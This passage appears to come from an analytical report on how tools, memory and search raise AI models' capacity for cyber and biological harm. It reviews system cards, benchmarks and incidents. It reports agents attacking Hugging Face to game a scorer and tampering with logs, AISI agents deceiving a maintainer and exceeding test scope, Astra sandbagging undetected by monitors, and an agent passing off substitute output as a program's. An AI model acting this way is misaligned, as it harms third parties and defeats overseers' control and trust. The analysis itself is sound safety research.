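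OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with much less outside expertise. OpenAI's own specialists asked Astra to find and use unknown flaws in a browser. They supervised it only for safety and to check the results, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the browser's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task).

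Astra produced a working attack in 29 hours, but against a version of the target that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The specialists then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra worked for long stretches without expert direction, although a person set the new goal. The card gives no result for Astra without the subagents or the web, so we can't tell how much either helped.

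### Scores with and without web search

OpenAI's *deep research system card*, from February 2025, compares the same system with and without web access. Deep research is an agent that searches the internet at length and writes reports on what it finds. In the hacking scores below, a challenge counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
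| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 27% | 28% |
| Background knowledge related to biological weapons | 87% | 90% |

The large gains in hacking came on public challenges to which people had posted solutions. OpenAI found many attempts in which the agent came across crucial steps or even the final answer. It calls this contamination, because the score then measures the ability to look up a solution rather than work one out.

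OpenAI therefore removed the attempts in which the agent had found hints or solutions. The success rate for a single attempt fell from 56.8% to 39% on college-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, so the web seems to have helped very little apart from providing answers to these particular challenges.

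Contaminated scores are still useful for assessing harm, because an attacker can also use published solutions. Their relevance depends on how often a target has a published solution. Accounts of how to break into a specific company are rare, but descriptions of flaws in widely used software are common, and the GPT-4 agent of Fang and colleagues did far better with such descriptions. The cleaned scores are a better guide to performance against unfamiliar targets, but the contaminated scores may be more accurate for targets with well-known weaknesses.

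Search added little in biology. For example, it raised the score by 4 percentage points on unpublished questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI had designed to be obscure to anyone outside the field. The model may have already stored most of the facts available online, or the remaining questions may have had no answer there.

Contamination can also affect scores that appear clean. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions with browsing, but later published a lower figure after doing more to prevent the model from accessing the answers.

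### Finding facts, judging them and combining them

A model with a search tool still has to find the relevant documents, notice which are wrong, and combine the rest. O'Brien and colleagues skipped nearly all of this work in their open-book test by giving the model the one abstract it needed.

The ChatGPT agent card has better evidence on finding and combining published information. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. The answers to some appeared in only one publication, while others required a specific set. The agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5.

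SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a different model might well beat o3 on them without being better overall. But SecureBio chose 15 hard virology questions in much the same way, and the agent failed on those just as o3 did. The agent's ability to search and combine sources is therefore the more likely explanation for its better results on the first set, though that set had only ten questions.

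An accident during testing suggests the same thing. On two other sets of questions, the agent's score dropped below o3's when it stopped making long chains of searches and calculations and answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning.

The agent was weaker at judgement. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They said it could compress days of research into minutes, but still gave wrong details, which could set a partly experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

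Access to a tool doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. When the agent couldn't install a program for designing proteins, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Browsing also didn't improve its score at reproducing published AI research, although the code for that research was online.

Combining sources into something new is even harder for models. Biosecurity experts tried 31 scenarios with deep research and found that it could connect scattered pieces of knowledge, but none of its designs was both novel and technically feasible. In a similar exercise five months later, experts found that ChatGPT agent summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help with new, workable threats beyond what existing resources offered. Both findings are expert opinions about 2025 systems, with no measured comparison group.

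### Search in the newest system card

The GPT-6 Astra card gives no paired biology scores with and without browsing. OpenAI has instead moved towards questions whose answers come from unpublished experiments and so aren't on the internet.

In one test, Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus shell would package their contents, a problem in virus engineering. It received 5,000 measured examples and could run code and search the web. Its ranking of new cases had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be perfect. A simple method based on an openly available protein model reached 0.288. OpenAI had set 0.600 as the level that would suggest a critical capability. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, so Astra's great improvement in hacking evidently brought no improvement on this task, even with search.

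Without search, a model still has a great deal of borrowed knowledge about computer attacks from its training. In one test, Astra received a description of a known flaw but failed to exploit it, then succeeded with a different known flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score on this test.

So the company built a second version with only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol. Astra also beat Sol in Irregular's tests on real products, which likewise ran without public internet access. Astra's advantage over Sol therefore doesn't come only from looking things up or remembering particular flaws.

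### Memory within a task

On long tasks, an agent can also lose track of what it has already learned. Everything it has read, done and concluded has to fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once.

Context windows have become large. Willison reports a test in which a model must retrieve eight items hidden in a long text. Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. But an agent with a budget of 100 million tokens, like those on AISI's ranges, can still exceed a window of a million tokens.

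When the context window fills up, the harness can drop the oldest text (truncation), let the model choose what notes to keep, or replace the history with a summary (compaction). The harness also determines whether the model keeps the reasoning it wrote before each action or starts afresh each time.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much these choices can matter. It is a set of small, turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so random trial and error scores poorly. Because the games require only very basic concepts, specialised human knowledge is of little use.

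OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, and the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol's context still listed recent actions with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn.

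When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI is not a neutral party, since it sells both the model and the two settings. It also did not report a separate score for each change.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

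ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, ran its own comparison in September 2026 on games that it doesn't fully publish. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The other, called Provider Adapter, retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

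| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most news stories compared 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score on each harness, but those come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the gap is about 36 percentage points. At low effort, it is about 80. With its reasoning retained, Astra did nearly as well however much effort it put into each move. Without it, extra effort generally helped, perhaps because the model could work out again what it had lost. (The better score with no reasoning than with low reasoning doesn't fit this explanation, and ARC Prize doesn't account for it.)

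Better memory was also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is too strong. Astra needed good memory to reach its best score. Sol also had good memory in OpenAI's experiment, where its reasoning was retained and its history compacted, but it scored only 38.3%. The two models played different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of 60 points can't be due to the harness alone.

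Tools can have a similar effect. In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra wrote its own programs for each game, including ones to read the board, predict moves and search for a route. No expert had prepared these programs, unlike the tools in Incalmo, though Astra had surely learned the programming techniques in training. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with basic tools for running commands and handling files. The same model scores 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The higher score comes from the harness's maker, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements.

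### What the games suggest about harmful planning

When an agent learns the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, it plans without a person's direction or a method made for that game. This is closer to a real project than solving a puzzle with every rule written out. A long harmful project would also require the agent to remember what it had tried and why those attempts failed, so testing an agent with poor memory could seriously underestimate the danger.

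There is no reason to expect memory to add 36 points to the success rate of a real attack. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed and deterministic and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a solution, the agent sees the result of each move at once, and no one in the game is trying to catch the player. In a physical project, one experiment might take weeks and give an ambiguous result, and remembering it perfectly wouldn't make it clearer.

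Singer and colleagues come closest to testing memory in an attack. In one version of their experiment, the models kept the five broad tasks but could not consult the toolkit's record of the network and possible routes through it. Depending on the model, they succeeded on one to five fewer of the ten networks. Removing the broad tasks did more damage, leaving no successes. Because the record included suggested routes, part of the loss from removing it may reflect missing advice about planning.

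All of these experiments concern memory within one task, not persistent memory, which an agent keeps from one session to the next. Persistent memory might let an agent resume a project after a month without a person reminding it where it had stopped, or avoid repeating a mistake from an earlier job.

Researchers could test this harmlessly by giving an agent a series of warehouse moves and comparing three conditions. In the first, the agent keeps its notes from earlier moves. In the second, they erase the notes after each move. In the third, they replace the notes with irrelevant ones of the same length, to check that any benefit comes from the content of the notes.

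### What each addition changes

Tools, memory and search reduce different kinds of dependence on people, and some increase one kind while reducing another. A toolkit, for example, lets a model work with less human help because people have already built a known method into the toolkit, but the model then depends more on their knowledge.

| Addition | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves | Evidence |
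|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-built toolkit | Stored facts about commands, and human help with carrying out steps | Known method, which is now in the toolkit | Success on 37 of 40 networks, against 3 without it (Singer and colleagues) |
| Partial solution code | Stored facts about how to carry out steps | Known method, which the code supplies, and a person to supply the code | Models solved two networks that they couldn't solve with a rough plan (OpenAI, ChatGPT agent) |
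| Web search | Stored facts | Known method, unless the model can combine sources in a new way | Hacking gains vanished without looked-up hints (OpenAI, deep research), but the agent got 4 of 10 literature questions right against 1.5 for o3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Known method, where the agent can learn the rules by trying, and human reminders | Stored facts, in any project that needs specialised knowledge | 98.6% against 62.7% at the same effort, in games only (ARC Prize) |
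| Freedom to write its own tools | Known method for the particular task | Stored facts about programming | Astra wrote software for each game, with no controlled comparison (ARC Prize) |
| Subagents and long runs | Human direction during the work | A person's goal, and stored or retrieved facts | A working browser attack after 29 hours, and 12 more for the official release, with no comparison run (OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra) |
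| Larger token budget | Human direction, if the agent can recover from its own mistakes | Stored facts and known method | Agents got further on AISI's ranges as the budget grew |

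## Misuse and incidents in real systems

In the simulated attacks, researchers built the target and could read a full record afterwards. Real incidents involve working systems and people who try to protect them, but there is no comparison group, and most public accounts come from organisations with an interest in how the incident is described. Some incidents begin with a person who directs a model to do harm, and these can show which parts of the work people still do themselves. In others, agents do something harmful that nobody asked for, which can show what they plan without a person's direction.

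### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and says is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

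Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

| Part of the campaign | The model's share | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Exploring a target | Nearly all | When to move from exploring to attacking |
| Moving deeper into a network | Most | Whether to use stolen logins and enter especially sensitive systems |
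| Collecting information | Most, including judging what was valuable | What to take in the end |
| Keeping records | All | Nothing |

The model's share of the work depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the model worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time. But they made nearly all the decisions about whom to attack and when to escalate, and these times exclude building the software that ran the campaign.

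It is less clear who planned the steps between those decisions. Anthropic writes that Claude broke complex attacks into smaller tasks for other copies of itself, but also that the group's software kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. If people wrote the phases into that software, they did much of the high-level planning in advance, as the programmers of the Incalmo toolkit did.

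Anthropic bases its estimate on the pace and pattern of the group's requests, which reached several operations per second. It says this pace proves that the model was working autonomously and not just advising someone. No person could work that fast, but an ordinary scanning program can, so the pace is better evidence of automation than of planning. Logs of Claude changing its approach after a setback would be stronger evidence of planning, but Anthropic's report includes none. The report also leaves out technical traces that another security company could look for in its own records.

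Claude also claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic considers these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 10% to 20% of the work that people did may therefore have been hard to automate.

GTG-1002's campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, and the group's own code mostly connected those tools to the model. Borrowed methods were evidently enough to break into some valuable targets. Anthropic says less experienced groups might now be able to do the same, but this campaign isn't evidence of that, because Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced.

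### Directed misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case most like GTG-1002 is a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. CyberScoop (2026) mentions this campaign and an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. According to CyberScoop's summary of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

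The undergraduates' case fits this claim, but one case can't establish it. Some students are excellent hackers, and nobody knows what these could have done with only the internet. The number of organisations in the Russian-aligned campaign also doesn't measure how much of the planning a model did.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for their orchestration rather than their technical skill. Orchestration here presumably means how well they combine models and tools into one operation. If so, human planning still matters a great deal in directed misuse, even when a model carries out most of the steps. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and the best planners may be the hardest to catch.

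### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cyber tests with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to message each other, and roughly 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a count of more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

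In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents mentioned in their messages. Agents were more likely to join the exchange when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do.

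Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped.

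Hugging Face had real defenders, and no one had planted weaknesses in its systems for the agents to find, so the incident is stronger evidence of what agents can do than a success on AISI's undefended ranges. It also shows that attackers may have two days before anyone shuts them out of a defended target.

### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out what the hidden data should be for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the data.

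The agents instead tried to fool the check they imagined, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal solutions. They had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

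OpenAI's report says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions, and Fortune (2026) also describes them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. This motive is hard to separate from wanting to learn about the scorer, since another agent's record might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully. Whichever motive the agents had, they attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, and none of these accounts suggests that they wanted to damage it.

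The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

### Which knowledge was borrowed and which planning was undirected

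Much of the knowledge behind the attack came from people. The agents had stored knowledge of software and hacking, and they retrieved the ExploitGym paper and some logins that users had accidentally exposed online. But OpenAI says the agents also discovered previously unknown flaws, so at least some of what they used was new, although they surely found it with familiar techniques.

Some of the agents' habits came from reinforcement learning, which can teach a model habits that nobody has written down. OpenAI's review found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't meant to access and for communicating through improvised channels.

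People gave each agent its original task and told it to use only the intended flaw. Nobody told the agents to contact each other, divide up the work or attack Hugging Face. The agents chose the targets and decided on each escalation themselves, whereas people made those decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign. They planned without human direction, but they looked up a lot of information and used known methods for much of the attack. As in AISI's simulations of unrequested attacks, the harmful plan served a task that a person had set.

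OpenAI says that the harness and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. This reduction does not measure any change in what the models are able to plan.

### What working together added

The agents shared discoveries, took on specialised roles and gave each other assignments. One agent that had nearly used up its budget passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more budget left. While active, this successor issued about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to it.

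The shared messages also served as a memory that outlasted any single agent. When an agent stopped, others could continue from its notes without a person telling them where the work stood. This is some of the best evidence so far that persistent memory lets agents carry a project forward, although nobody tested the same agents without it.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Some experiments required a group because an agent stops running when it submits its answer, and only other agents could then learn how the scorer responded. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to get this information for the others.

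Coordination often broke down. Agents had a rule that others could veto a risky action, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated, and the investigators couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July for unknown reasons, so nobody knows how much further they would have got.

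A fair test would give two groups of agents the same harmless project and the same total budget, and allow only one group to communicate. The communicating group might not always do better, because copies of a model that share what they learn can pass mistakes as well as successes to hundreds of others. In this case, hundreds of agents worked for days to get around a check that didn't exist.

### AISI's runs with live internet access

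Later that month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had given the models open internet access and turned off their developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are weak evidence of stable rates, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

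In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

One failure against a careful person is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier suggestion that models are worse at plans that depend on how people will behave.

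AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also went outside the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, and it can't yet say when they understood that their targets were real. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the behaviour "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

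Giving agents instructions didn't make them controllable in OpenAI's or AISI's tests, or in the earlier simulations. OpenAI's instructions even stated clearly which method was allowed.

### Three kinds of scale

The cases differ in which of the three kinds of scale they involve.

| Case | Harm to many people | Many plans at once | One long plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations targeted and a handful breached | Yes, against several targets in parallel | Work over several days, with people approving each escalation |
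| Hugging Face | One main victim, with limited use of other companies' services | No, about 700 agents joined one attack | About five days from first contact to lockout, shared among many agents |
| AISI's runs | None found, although the malicious code could have reached the project's users | Mostly one sustained effort | Actions over about four days in separate runs |

None of these cases comes close to mass harm. GTG-1002 is the clearest example of many plans at once, and people still had to choose the targets and check the results.

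In the Hugging Face attack, many copies worked on one long plan, which weakens the assumption that one unrepaired mistake ends a plan. When one agent in a group fails or runs out of budget, another can take over, so the group can carry out a longer plan than any agent could complete alone. Horizons measured on single agents may therefore underestimate what a group can do, at least when its members can share results and a failed attempt does little to set the group back.

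### What incident reports leave out

Unlike trial results, incident reports rarely include failed attempts. Anthropic has reported how many organisations GTG-1002 targeted, but not how many other groups tried something similar and gave up. Models would look less useful to attackers if those failures were included, and more useful if successful attacks that nobody noticed were too. The published cases don't show which are more common.

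Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says in an Associated Press story carried by WDBO that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. They are a reasonable guide to what has been possible but a poor one to what most misuse looks like. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer may leave no record with any AI company.

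AISI's count of 10 runs out of 122 is unusual because the total is known. OpenAI gave only an approximate total for the 1,200 agents on its message board, saying it had launched tens of thousands. If that means at least 20,000, at most about 6% took part. Both figures come from tests with safeguards turned off, so neither can be used to estimate how often ordinary users' agents would do the same.

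Most of the accounts come from interested parties. AI companies want to appear open and in control, and a frightening incident can also advertise how capable a model is. AISI was investigating its own test. The METR and Redwood investigation is more independent, since the investigators took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models. But OpenAI set the dates, asked for one of the seven agreed questions and could remove non-public information. The investigators say their report discloses any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

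The investigators had so many records that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. It sometimes adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this concern influenced some of their editorial decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

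The agents had altered some of the evidence, leaving false entries about what an agent had done in about 7% of the records. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects this could take weeks or months per incident.

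## Risk thresholds and expert forecasts

Developers need to judge how dangerous a model is before it causes harm, so several publish thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. OpenAI's higher threshold also depends partly on what a model can do without human involvement.

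### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

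| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment, makes a "regulated or novel" biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without people, or devises and executes new attack strategies against hardened targets from "only a high level desired goal" |

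A model can reach the Critical threshold without inventing anything. It would qualify if it could run laboratory equipment and make a long-known regulated agent by itself. A model could also find unknown software flaws with familiar techniques.

The framework defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which is more training than the participants in Reflection's trial of Beam had. It also measures help against the tools available in 2021, but uplift trials usually give the comparison group today's internet, so a trial that finds no difference doesn't quite show that a model is below the High threshold.

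Long-range Autonomy is the OpenAI risk category closest to independent planning of harm. It covers a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions that amounts to a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and to deceive people along the way if necessary. OpenAI has not yet set a High or Critical level for this category because it is still working out how to define and measure the risk. The same is true of nuclear and radiological weapons, although radiological planning was the one field where Gupta and colleagues found material uplift from Amazon's model.

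A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that the April 2025 version was still in use in late October.

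### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one of which, CB-1, covers known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on the policy, gives its definition as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The notes give an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

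Anthropic (2026) says that version 3.3 of the policy, in force since May 2026, revised CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, to track the danger better. The earlier wording was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. A model meets the new threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification and not a change of substance, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, since a model might save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best member.

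Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. The framework has no separate level for new weapons.

### A model that only repeats known methods

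Suppose a model can clearly explain every published method in biology, answer a beginner's questions and correct their mistakes, but never suggests anything that people haven't already written down. It has no tools, so it can't carry anything out.

| Threshold | Would the model cross it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Yes, if its explanations meaningfully help novices create a known threat |
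| Anthropic, CB-1 | Yes, if it significantly helps people with a basic background make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind, weapons level (2025) | Yes, if its help adds enough expected harm |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | No, because it automates nothing |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | No, because it offers nothing new and can't make anything itself |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | No, because it can't do a leading specialist's original work |

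With tools, the same model might reach High in cybersecurity by automating known attacks. It would still be below Critical, which requires finding unknown flaws or devising new strategies.

The companies therefore allow for serious harm without a new plan, which the sceptical argument assumes is necessary. A model that can't devise anything new could still cross three of these thresholds if it helped its users enough. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that practical skill is the main barrier, clear explanations may not be enough to overcome it. The eight-week laboratory trial was too small to settle whether they are.

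Chan and colleagues recommend measuring uplift separately for different groups of users, and testing information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure one at a time. A single yes or no on CB-1 does not show how uplift varies between users and tasks. Chan and colleagues also point out that a small improvement for a state programme could matter more than a large one for a lone amateur, because the state already has specialists and equipment.

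### The evidence behind the Astra decision

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that it now believed the model met the threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI had deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only seven months earlier.

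OpenAI cites evidence from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. On the benchmarks, Astra got a perfect score on known flaws and far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 newer ones, where it also found and exploited two unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, Astra produced working attacks on a hardened operating system and a browser.

Deciding that this evidence meets the definition still took judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples involve one browser and one operating system. Both are hard targets, so it's reasonable to expect Astra to succeed against others, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems or what success rate would make a model Critical.

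The evidence also covers only one of the two abilities that would each be enough to meet the threshold. It shows that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. It does not show that Astra can devise a whole new attack strategy when given only a goal, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. The designation is therefore strong evidence of technical skill but weaker evidence of planning ability.

OpenAI has since released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security reports that it costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, half the price of its predecessor, and that most of ChatGPT's paying users can use it. It has the same protections as Astra. If those protections fail, the low price would greatly help an attacker who wants to run many attempts at once.

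### Anthropic's decisions on biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that required them, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025). It judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, one reason was that the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. This evidence is relevant but doesn't quite match CB-1, which describes help for people with basic training.

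Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the same way.

The CB-2 conclusion fits the public record. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. But few researchers would attempt that experiment, and fewer would publish it, so the lack of a study is weak evidence that models couldn't do it.

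gentic.news argues that this difficulty pushes companies towards finding that a threshold has not been crossed. Nobody can safely test the full development of a new weapon, so conclusive evidence of crossing may never appear. It proposes intermediate warning levels, which would let a company act on partial evidence. Anthropic did add protections related to CB-2 despite its negative conclusion, so in this case the label mattered less than the argument suggests.

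Negative conclusions can also be wrong because a model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. The company mostly found this by instructing the model to underperform, and hasn't shown that Astra hid any ability on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework calls for finding a way around such underperformance or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do, but neither is easy when nobody knows how much a model is holding back.

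### What "cannot rule out" means

Critics object that "cannot rule out" is not a finding, because a company could say it about almost any capable model and readers still wouldn't know whether the model can do the dangerous thing.

It can still be a good reason to act. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adding if

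*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of safeguards, a developer should add them whenever the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 5%. A developer who is 90% sure that a model is below the threshold could therefore still be right to treat it as if it were above, because the remaining 10% exceeds 5%. The ratio of 20 is invented, and it could be far higher for a mass-casualty weapon.

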